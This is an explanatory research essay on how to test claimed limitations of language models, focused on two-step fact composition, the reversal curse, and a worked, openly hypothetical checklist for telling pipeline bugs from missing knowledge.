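Transformers can combine two facts to answer a question, and a single well-controlled success is enough to refute the claim that they cannot. The clearest success comes from OLMo 7B. Its developers published the training data in the order used for training, so Yang and colleagues could check that a question's subject and answer had never appeared together in any training sequence. There were 110 such questions for which OLMo could recall both single facts at some point. It gave the right combined answer to 13 of them at some stage of training, and for 12 of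 those it began to do so only after it had learned both facts. The success rate is low, but memorisation cannot explain these correct answers.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a standard transformer on invented text. It answered almost no two-step questions whose middle entity had not appeared in a two-step training example. They then built *looped* transformers, which run the same layers twice, and passed the middle entity to the second loop in the form of an ordinary input token. Two of the three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. This fix works like writing down the middle entity's name, but inside the network, which supports the idea that the middle entity is normally in the wrong form.

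Zhang and Chen's standard transformer failed to learn the skill from one body of text, but that does not show the model is unable to perform it. The results for their looped models also depended on how the models were trained. When a looped model was trained on every token in the text, as ordinary language models are, its accuracy on the same questions rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

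A more limited version of the third claim does hold. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer cannot solve certain kinds of problems without written reasoning, however well it is trained. They say it is unclear how much these limits matter in practice for models with more than a hundred layers.

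## Reverse questions: a limitation that survived its checks

A language model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, which researchers call the *reversal curse*. In 2023, for instance, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This reported failure has held up better than the claim about two-step questions, which researchers narrowed after a less artificial experiment contradicted it.

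### Invented people, described in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this on fictitious people, so no model could have read about them before. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions. In 30 facts the name came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and in another 30 the description came first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be reversed.

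The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data and then asked about the one-way facts in new wordings. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, was right.

| Order in training | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the scorer required an exact match, and a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

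The names column contains an unusually close positive control. Both rows use the same question templates, answer type and scorer, and only the order in training differs. A scorer that rejected long names would have lowered both scores.

As with the two-step questions, zero accuracy could hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the log probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs, three for each of four model sizes. In one run of the largest model, the log probability averaged −10.47 for the right name, a probability of about 1 in 35,000, and −10.28 for the random name.

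This comparison is less sensitive than it looks because each run covered only 30 names. Judging by the reported p-values, it could easily have missed a 50% rise in the right name's probability, though most runs would have revealed a tenfold rise. The right name also averaged slightly below the random one in 11 of the 12 runs. This may be because some of the random names came from the description-first facts, so the model had learned to give them as answers.

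### Celebrities and their parents

To test real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities from the film database IMDb. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, ten times per question. GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs, and in 28% of all attempts.

The paper's summary compares the 79% with the 33%, but the two figures cover different sets of questions. GPT-4 supplied all 1,573 pairs, so its score for naming the parent in those pairs is automatically 100%. The gap is therefore larger than the summary suggests, unless GPT-4 made up some of the parents, because reverse questions about invented parents have no right answer.

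### Artefacts that could explain the result

The two tests differ greatly in how well they exclude other explanations.

| Possible artefact | Invented people | Celebrities' parents |
|---|---|---|
| Poor training settings | Reverse accuracy stayed near zero with 20 combinations of settings for a small GPT-3 and 12 for Llama 7B | Does not apply, since the researchers did no training |
| Wording | Ten new wordings, which worked for facts trained in the matching order | Weak: one main wording, and a slight change might raise the score |
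| Scoring | The scorer accepted names, and the probability comparison did not depend on it | Ten attempts allowed for answers that named a sibling |
| Rarity of the reversed name | All the names were new to the model | Not checked: the parent is usually much less famous than the child |
| Invalid reversal | Each description was meant to fit one person | Not checked: a parent may share a name with someone else |
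| Refusal to discuss private people | Does not apply | Llama 1 models without such training also named parents much more often than children |

The check on wording has another weakness for the celebrities. The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if necessary and included an example of that reply. Tao and colleagues found with other questions that blocking such a reply can reveal more correct answers. In a post about the paper, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, the researchers note that GPT-4 can sometimes answer the question about Tom Cruise with a different prompt. They also call their conclusions from the celebrities tentative, because they did not know what text GPT-4 had been trained on. The case for the reversal curse rests mainly on the results for the invented people.

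More data about the invented people did not help. With 40,000 training documents instead of 3,600, the smallest GPT-3 model named the person 99.9% of the time in the trained order and never in reverse. The researchers ran this version only once.

They also put the fact in the prompt and asked for its reverse. After three worked examples, GPT-3 models of all four sizes answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time. The models could therefore understand a reversed question and write the answer in a form the scorer accepted. *Latent learning* (2025) likewise reports that models can learn to reverse a fact in the prompt, but generally not one that is only in their parameters.

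#### Other code and other training

Independent experiments make it unlikely that a fault in one team's training code caused the zeros. Berglund and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how strongly individual training texts influence a model's answers. Texts that mentioned the two items in the order of the question had far more influence than texts in the reverse order.

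Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch to test whether models fail on reverse questions because they do not understand inverse relations. Suppose the training text says that A is the father of B. Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing that "son" is the inverse of "father", but A still comes before B, as in the training text. In the best settings, models answered over 95% of such questions correctly. They did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", although it uses the same relation word as the training text.

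The same gap appeared for relations that are their own inverse, such as "friend", so the order of the names explains the gap better than a misunderstanding of the relation does. Accuracy was nearly the same in both directions for facts about people's jobs, which appeared in both orders in training. Most of these results come from single runs on template-generated text, and jobs may be easier to learn than relatives.

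### Why the reverse direction stays unlearned

A theorem from February 2026 shows how this can happen in a very small transformer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, studied a model with one layer whose input is a name *s* and a relation *r*. The model gives each possible answer *y* a score:

score(*y*) = ½*M*(*y*, *s*) + ½*M*(*y*, *r*)

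Here *M* is a table of learned numbers, and *M*(Bob, Alice) is the support that the input "Alice" gives to the answer "Bob".

Suppose the training facts are that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. Training raises *M*(Bob, Alice) and *M*(Dan, Carol). To name Bob's wife, the model needs *M*(Alice, Bob) to be higher than *M*(Carol, Bob). But Bob appears in training only as an answer, so training doesn't raise either number above the other. The relation also supports both women equally. By the theorem, Alice and Carol end up with exactly the same score. This fits the 2023 finding that the right name was no more likely than a random one.

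The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model always gives equal attention to the name and the relation.
- Every name has its own separate vector and shares nothing with other names.
- The vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband".
- Gradient descent uses a small enough learning rate and fits the training facts, and the associated optimisation problem has a single best solution.

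Large models meet none of the first three conditions exactly. They have many layers, learn where to attend and build names from shared tokens. In ordinary text, "Bob" also becomes an input as soon as the sentence continues. The theorem therefore identifies a plausible cause but does not prove that large models must fail. Ma and colleagues also prove that the same one-layer model can answer the reverse question if the training data includes sentences that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". So that model's failure comes from the training data, not from a limit on what the network can represent.

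#### Making the model predict the missing side

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested the cause by changing what models had to predict. They call A the *source* and B the *target*. In one test, they trained small models on 20,000 facts about abstract symbols and presented all but 200 of them in both orders. With ordinary next-token training, the models reversed almost none of the remaining 200, despite having seen thousands of other facts in both orders.

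The researchers then used two training methods that hide words and make the model restore them. One was the method behind BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a gap. The other gave Gemma 3, an ordinary left-to-right model, a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence. On the invented celebrities, reverse accuracy rose to 86.4% with BERT and 45.0% with Gemma 3. When the researchers never hid the source, it fell to 0% with both methods, and the same happened on abstract symbols and nonsense words.

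This is good evidence of cause, because the models were still trained to restore the other words. But predicting the source was not always enough. On the abstract symbols, the BERT method succeeded reliably only when training hid both source and target, at different times or together. In another experiment, the target appeared in every training sentence, but the model never had to predict it. The model then failed to produce the target even in the original order.

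Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the successful models stored each fact as a single entry that works in both directions. They compared the activations a model uses to produce B given A with those it uses to produce A given B, and found them far apart. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. For Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. For BERT, it mostly misclassified the step as one to another fact about the same source. The researchers conclude that the two directions behave like separate entries.

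That conclusion is less secure than the one about prediction. The activations lead to different answers, so they would probably be some distance apart even if the model stored the fact only once. And as the researchers acknowledge, a linear probe's failure does not rule out a non-linear connection, as was also true for chief executives.

### Remedies and what they cost

Most proposed remedies give the model practice at predicting the source. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once in normal order and once reversed with names and other chosen phrases kept intact. This doubles the number of training tokens. Changing the training objective can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps, and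 0% for Llama.

Diffusion language models, which restore hidden words in any order, are also less prone to the reversal curse. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) show that a one-layer version stores the support B gives to A as a single number, regardless of where the two words appear. Training the model to fill the gap in "[gap] is B" can therefore help it fill the gap in "B is [gap]". The support A gives to B is a different number, so this result is consistent with separate storage. However, *DiffER* (2026) reports a collapse on reverse questions in a diffusion model, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that editing a fact may still have no effect when the question is asked in the reverse direction.

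Ma and colleagues tried their self-linking sentences on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 randomly matched couples. "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" raised reverse accuracy from zero to about 50% when each forward fact was repeated six times. The model sometimes learned a shortcut and said that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers but only about 10% when they had three tokens. Relations between people with long names may therefore look especially hard to reverse.

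Some evidence suggests that a model can learn reversal from examples. In a preliminary experiment in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a small Qwen model memorised 100 facts about mothers and then learned the reverse of 50 of them. The longer it had spent memorising, the better it reversed the other 50. The experiment covers only one relation, but it is a reason not to treat the reversal failure in next-token training as universal.

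### Reverse questions for frontier models

Calderon and colleagues included reverse questions in WikiProfile, their test of Wikipedia facts, and validated them more carefully than the questions in the celebrity test. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has several right answers, so WikiProfile's version also names the director. A check for invalid or trivial pairs removed 31.5% of the facts that had reached that stage, and a later check that used web searches to find questions with multiple answers removed another 13.1%.

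Without thinking, GPT-5 answered both reverse questions correctly for 74% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 82.9% for the direct questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. The pattern remained when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. These checks matter because the test for encoding asks for the same answer as the direct questions, which could have favoured them.

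The nine-point gap is much smaller than the gap for invented people. Frontier models have probably read many of these facts in both orders, whereas the invented facts appeared in only one. WikiProfile therefore shows how far the problem persists in practice, but not how a model would handle a fact it had read in only one order.

The gap disappeared when the models chose from four options. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Thinking also reduced GPT-5's gap from nine points to two, raising its score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones.

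A low score on reverse questions is therefore poor evidence that the fact is missing. The model can often produce B from A and pick A from a list, so the evidence better supports the claim that it cannot produce A from B. Calderon and colleagues go further and argue that models hold a two-way association that they fail to recall. That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence for separate storage, because if the link from B to A is a separate entry that one-way training never creates, the model should be unable to recognise A as the answer.

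#### Recognition that works forwards

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They trained chat models on the invented people from the 2023 study, then tested the models with and without answer options. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on questions that give the description and ask for the name. Free answers are scored by the share of the right answer's words that appear in the response. Guessing among the options would score 25%.

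| Order in training | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The model could choose some names that it was unable to produce, and it could barely choose others that it produced. When Lin and colleagues asked four other models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started with a name from the options. One wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", although the training text credited Uriah Hawthorne.

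This suggests that the models look up each name in the options and check whether its description fits. That works for name-first facts, because the models have learned to go from name to description. It fails for description-first facts, because they have learned only the opposite direction. If so, a model can choose the right option without a link from B to A.

The same could be true of WikiProfile. In the reverse version of the question about Bobby Paterson, a model could start from the option "Love and Money" and recall the band's bassist, which amounts to answering the direct question. Thinking might work similarly if the model lists possible bands and checks each one. Calderon and colleagues did not test this explanation, but reading the models' intermediate text would show how often the models do this.

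Recognition and thinking therefore show that the model has stored the fact in some usable form, but not that it has stored the reverse link. A researcher who finds that "mother of" works and "child of" fails can report that the model does not produce the child from the mother's name. To claim that the model has a link from mother to child but fails to use it, the researcher would need a test that the model could not pass by starting from the child.

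## An order of tests, worked through on one failing relation

The reversal curse still appeared after it was checked, but several other reported failures turned out to come from code or experimental design. In each of the seven cases below, one test did the most to distinguish between the explanations.

| Case | Symptom | Where the fault lay | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks after Transformers 4.54 | Hooks read or edited the wrong activations without crashing | Hook code written for the old output format | Dumas checked output shapes and the effect of edits automatically |
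| DROP | Most models scored close to zero | The stop rule and the normaliser | Hugging Face and the Zeno team read the outputs |
| ROME | A single edit could wreck a model | Code that departed from the published formula | *Rebuilding ROME* repeated the edits with consistent keys |
| Linear probe | A linear map rarely gave the model's own answer for chief executives | The map, since the model knew the names | Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model had answered correctly |
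| Hidden knowledge | 1,000 attempts produced no right answer | Recall, for at least some facts | Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers with a probe trained on other facts |
| Two-step questions | Models could not combine two facts | Partly the invented facts, partly the models | Balesni and colleagues replaced one invented fact with a real one |
| Reverse questions | Models trained on "A is B" could not name A | Next-token training on one order | Berglund and colleagues compared the same questions after training in each order |

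All seven cases produced a plausible bad result and no error message. The deciding test usually changed one part of the experiment and kept the rest the same. Researchers could check the hooks against the original model code, but the official DROP scorer and the original ROME code contained the faults, so researchers had to read outputs or go back to a formula. Nobody has found a serious bug in the other four cases, where the open question was what the model had stored and could use.

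Blaming the code can also be a mistake. *Position* (2026) describes an evaluation program for AI agents that do research. When scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result, the developers suspected their own program, but the limit came from a component that the agent's language model chose every time.

### Eleven tests, cheapest first

The table assumes a low score on one relation and an experiment that uses hooks. Without hooks, the first two tests drop out.

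| Test | Criterion | What it rules out if met |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run | The same prompts score just as low in the original code without hooks | The hooks as the cause |
| Unchanged-input hook | A hook that writes back what it reads leaves the complete output unchanged | A hook that alters something by accident |
| Parity test | Logits match the original code, apart from rounding, on the failing relation's own prompts | Errors in a reimplementation |
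| Positive control | Known facts with answers of the same length and format score high | Most faults in generating or scoring such answers |
| Hand scoring of about 50 outputs | A person finds few right answers among those the code rejected | A scorer that causes most of the failures |
| Baselines | The better relation scores far above a constant answer and a guess from the name | A gap that comes from guessing |
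| Paraphrases | The score stays low in several sensible wordings | One unlucky template |
| Recognition | The model picks the right option well above chance | A complete lack of relevant information |
| Source-context completion | The model completes a passage like its training text, and clues alone rarely suffice | Missing storage as the main cause |
| Second codebase and model | Separate code gives the same low score, and another model does well on the same questions | A fault in one program, or questions nobody could answer |
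| Targeted training | Training on some facts improves recall of others that the training text left out | A recall failure that training cannot change |

If a test finds a fault, the researcher repairs it and repeats the earlier tests before going on. A failure at recognition or source-context completion instead suggests that the model has not stored the facts. Reading a few outputs takes little time, so it is worth doing at the start as well.

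The first six tests usually take minutes or hours. The tests of storage cost more because each fact needs several questions and each question needs several answers. Calderon and colleagues report that their full set of questions costs about $500 for one frontier model and 2,150 facts. At that rate, 200 facts would cost around $50, not counting the time needed to write the questions. Training costs the most, and its results are the hardest to interpret.

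It helps to write down each criterion before seeing the result. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) did this in a study of *quantised* models, which store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. The researchers recorded in a dated plan how they would attribute each failure. They released the plan with their results but had not registered it publicly beforehand.

### Six chief executives out of 200

Suppose a researcher wants to know what happens when the activation at a prompt's last token is replaced with one from another prompt. The researcher starts with a control run, in which a hook stores that activation and writes the same values back. This should change nothing. The control run gets 164 of 200 capitals right and 6 of 200 chief executives. (These figures are invented, as are all the others in this example.)

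Each question about a company names a year, because companies change their chief executives. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only facts that do not change. The scorer accepts an output if it begins with the person's full name or surname.

Chance in the choice of facts could explain a small gap between two relations. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that effect might be. The Wilson interval for a proportion *p* out of *n* facts, with *z* = 1.96, runs from the first of these quantities minus the second to the first plus the second:

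- centre: (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width: *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For the chief executives, *p* is 0.03 and *n* is 200, which gives an interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. For capitals, the interval is 76% to 87%, so chance does not explain the gap.

The familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small tests. If a model gets 0 of 50 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. Wilson's interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations. With 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, with a separate interval for each sub-task, which here means each relation. *How to Run Statistics over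 LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settled on Wilson's interval for answers that are either right or wrong.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If a bug rejects every long name, testing more companies will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The researcher now does the reference run with the same 400 prompts. From here the example can go two ways.

### If the reference run scores 122

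Without the hook, the model names 122 of the 200 chief executives, so the low score came from the hook. Both runs used the same companies, so the comparison is stronger than one between two separate samples. The hook turned 116 right answers into wrong ones and no wrong answers into right ones.

The researcher next compares the hooked run with the reference run token by token. The probabilities for the first new token match exactly, so checking only those would have missed the bug. The second new token differs in nearly every output, and many outputs read "Tim Tim Tim". The hook stores the activation during the first pass but writes it back in every later pass too, so the model keeps receiving the end of the prompt and tends to repeat the first word it generated.

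The scorer accepts "Paris Paris Paris" because it begins with "Paris", but rejects "Tim Tim Tim" because it begins with neither "Tim Cook" nor "Cook". The researcher limits the hook to the first pass and reruns everything. All 400 outputs now match the reference run, and the score for chief executives is 122.

#### Why the bug looked like missing knowledge

A bug that harms every relation is easy to spot because capitals fail too. This one depended on the number of tokens in the answer, which differs greatly between the two relations. Other bugs depend on the length of the subject, its position in the prompt or the format of the answer. The ROME fault, for example, mostly affected single-token subjects at the start of a prompt.

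*Matching* tests for this by comparing facts that share the suspected feature but come from different relations. Here the researcher groups the facts by the length of the model's answer in the reference run.

| Answer in the reference run | Capitals with hook | Capitals without | Chief executives with hook | Chief executives without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 164 of 172 | 164 of 172 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
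| More than one token | 0 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 0 of 192 | 116 of 192 |

With the hook, long answers fail in both relations. The gap between 82% and 3% came almost entirely from the relations' different mixes of long and short answers. The table also shows that the bug had turned 26 right answers about capitals into wrong ones, which the overall score of 82% didn't reveal.

Matching is weak when the feature and the relation nearly coincide, because few examples are left to compare. Only 28 capitals have long answers, and the confidence interval for 0 of 28 reaches 12%. A better test keeps the fact and changes the feature. The researcher could ask for surnames only, so that some of the same chief executives' names become one-token answers. Yang and colleagues did something similar with ROME when they put random text before the subject, and when they removed the start token from models that had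 seemed immune.

The relations being compared also need to involve similarly famous facts. People write more about capitals than about most chief executives, so a lower score on chief executives may reflect obscure facts rather than difficulty with the relation. One good comparison is a second relation with the same subjects, such as the city where each of the 200 companies has its headquarters, because it keeps the companies' names and fame the same. Its answers are cities rather than people, so the researcher also needs a relation whose answers are people's names.

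### If the reference run also scores 6

Suppose instead that the hook works and the reference run gives identical outputs. The researcher then runs the remaining tests, up to the second codebase and model.

| Test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Parity test on 20 of the company prompts | Differences no larger than rounding | |
| Positive control: authors of famous books | 47 of 50 | 84% to 98% |
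| Hand scoring of rejected answers | 2 of 50 were right | 1% to 13% |
| Baseline: the most common name every time | 2 of 200 | |
| Five wordings | 4 to 9 of 200 each | |
| Recognition with four options | 128 of 200 | 57% to 70% |
| Source-context completion | 134 of 200 | 60% to 73% |
| Same model in a separate codebase | 6 of 200 | 1% to 6% |
| Larger model in the same pipeline | 149 of 200 | 68% to 80% |

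The authors' names are as long as the chief executives' names, so the code can generate and score answers of that length. The score for the same companies' headquarters is 121 of 200, so the company names don't cause a general difficulty either.

**Hand scoring.** The 50 answers come from the 194 that the code rejected. If 4% of all the rejected answers were right, the true score would be about 14 of 200 instead of 6. At the top of the interval for that percentage, the score would be about 32, or 16%, still far below the score for capitals. The person scoring should not know what the code decided, so the 50 should be mixed with some accepted answers.

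Scoring faults are common enough to justify the hour this check takes. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of evaluation programs, 43.3% of the reported issues with algorithmic errors concerned the scoring of individual answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes scoring code that searched for a single capital letter as the chosen option, so it read a reply beginning "I can determine that" as option I. The researchers found their measurement faults only by reading the exact prompts and replies and by comparing how many answers each condition had left after parsing failures. A similar count of unparsed answers for each relation takes one line of code.

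**Baselines.** The baseline matters little when the model gets only 6 of 200 right. Four of those six answers are for companies named after their chief executive, as Dell is after Michael Dell. The model could have copied the name from the question, so even these correct answers are poor evidence of recall.

**Paraphrases.** Five wordings produce 1,000 answers about only 200 companies. If 30 of the answers are right, treating all 1,000 as independent would shrink the interval from 1.4–6.4% to 2.1–4.3%, even though no new companies were tested. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual formula also fails for questions grouped in this way. The simple remedy is to report one interval for each wording.

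**Recognition.** If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 64% gives *k* = 0.52, or about 104 facts. This estimate assumes well-matched wrong options, such as executives from the same industry.

**Source-context completion.** Clues in the passages may let the model guess some answers, so the researcher also tries 50 passages about chief executives appointed after the model's training data ends. The model completes 4 of them, or 8%. If it guesses the same share of the facts it has not stored, then 67% = *k* + 0.08(1 − *k*), where *k* is the share it has stored. This gives *k* = 0.64, so the model has probably stored about 128 of the 200 facts, though it names only 6 when asked.

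The main problem is therefore recall. There is no good evidence that the model stores the other 72 or so facts. If the model can think before answering, another run with thinking turned on would show how many of the 128 it can recover. The larger model's score of 149 shows that a model can answer most of the questions, but it is only weak evidence about why the smaller one fails.

### How much a passed check should count

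A passed check makes a fault less likely by an amount that depends on how often a faulty pipeline would also pass. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of a fault after a pass = odds before × P(pass if faulty) / P(pass if sound)

Suppose that, before any checks, the researcher thinks it 60% likely that faulty code or scoring explains the low score on chief executives. The odds of this explanation are then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The researcher next runs the control with book authors. Sound code would pass it 95% of the time, and faulty code might pass 30% of the time because some faults affect only the company prompts. If the control passes, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.30/0.95, or 0.47, a probability of 32%.

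If the control used one-token capitals, faulty code might pass 90% of the time, since a bug in handling long answers would not affect them. A pass would then lower the probability of a fault only from 60% to 59%.

Suppose the researcher adds a control with film directors, and it passes too. If the two controls' results were independent, both when the code is faulty and when it is sound, the probability of a fault would fall from 32% to 13%. But both controls use the same hook, tokeniser and scorer, so the director control would probably miss a fault that the author control missed. If it would miss such a fault 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 31%.

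Santillana found that the decoding step that deleted special tokens in an evaluation script also appeared in a working agent, and that an export tool had a closely related fault. Agreement among such tools would have been poor evidence that any of them was right. Running the same test on different hardware helps detect only faults in the hardware and its software. *Broken on Arrival* did this for five suspect models, which scored 0 of 15 on both NVIDIA and Apple chips. It also checked the pipeline's code by running healthy models from the same families through it. The researchers still found a scoring fault in one task, but correcting it changed none of their verdicts.

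A check with different weak points is therefore more useful than another control of the same kind. After testing book authors, the researcher would learn more by scoring 50 answers by hand, or by sending the company prompts through separate code, than by testing film directors too.

### Training as a test

If the model has stored the names but does not recall them, a little training on questions about chief executives might help. But training can also teach the model the facts it was meant to reveal. After training on all 200 questions and answers, a score of 200 would show only that the model can learn 200 names.

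The researcher therefore trains on 100 of the companies and holds out the other 100. Suppose the model had completed the source passage for 67 of the held-out companies and failed on 33. The results might look like this:

| Facts | Right before training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 3 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Held out, passage completed | 3 of 67 | 41 of 67 |
| Held out, passage not completed | 0 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

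The 98 is no evidence of earlier storage, but the 41 is good evidence, because learning who runs one company does not reveal who runs another. A better answer format does not explain the 41 either, since it should have helped the 33 companies too. The two held-out groups might still differ in fame, so the researcher should compare companies with similar numbers of page views.

Held-out facts must not leak into the training set. In 2016 Jack Dorsey ran both Twitter and Square, so a researcher who trains on one and tests on the other has already shown the model the correct name. The safest split puts all companies that share a chief executive on the same side. Training articles also need to be checked, since a passage about one company may name the chief executive of a held-out rival.

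Santillana's repaired model gave different results on the two kinds of test. Prompted with examples from its own training data, it produced 246 well-formed tool calls, of which 243 copied the training text exactly. On 166 new prompts that required a call and named things absent from that data, it passed 54%. The model had therefore learned to do more than copy, which testing on the training examples alone could not have shown.

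A failed training run is weak evidence that a model cannot learn something. The same model had gone through about 6 billion tokens of training that included tool calls without learning to make them reliably. A later run of 2,202 steps, which took a little over three hours on one GPU, succeeded. Results also vary between runs. Santillana trained two copies with the same settings but a different random order of examples. At the same point in training, one correctly avoided an unnecessary tool call on 39% of prompts and the other on 57%. Comparing training methods therefore takes several runs of each.

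### What the evidence allows one to write

A conclusion should be no stronger than the tests justify. For the example in which the reference run also scored 6, the strongest statements they support are as follows.

| Evidence so far | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| The score alone | "The pipeline scored 6 of 200 on chief executives." |
| Reference run, hook check and parity test | "The original model also scores 6 of 200 with this prompt and scorer." |
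| Positive control, hand scoring, baselines and paraphrases as well | "The model rarely names these chief executives when asked directly, in any of five wordings." |
| Recognition and source-context completion as well | "The model appears to have stored about 128 of these facts but recalls few of them directly." |
| Separate code and a larger model as well | "The failure is not specific to one codebase, and the larger model does much better." |
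| Held-out facts improve after training | "Training on other companies improves this model's recall of facts it had probably stored." |

If the model had instead failed the recognition and passage tests while succeeding on similar facts, we could report that we found no evidence that it has stored these facts. We couldn't conclude that it hasn't stored them, since these tests can miss stored facts.

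A report on a failed relation should include:

- the exact model file, its number format and the versions of the libraries;
- the prompts, any chat template, the decoding settings and the stop rule;
- the scoring code, the accepted names and the raw outputs;
- counts and intervals for each relation, with the number of unparsed answers;
- the tests in the order in which the researcher ran them, including any that failed before a repair, and the tests nobody ran.

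The researcher will often have to add the intervals by hand, because only 22.8% of the programs examined in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* could estimate uncertainty. The raw outputs matter most if someone later finds a fault in the scorer, as Hugging Face did with DROP.
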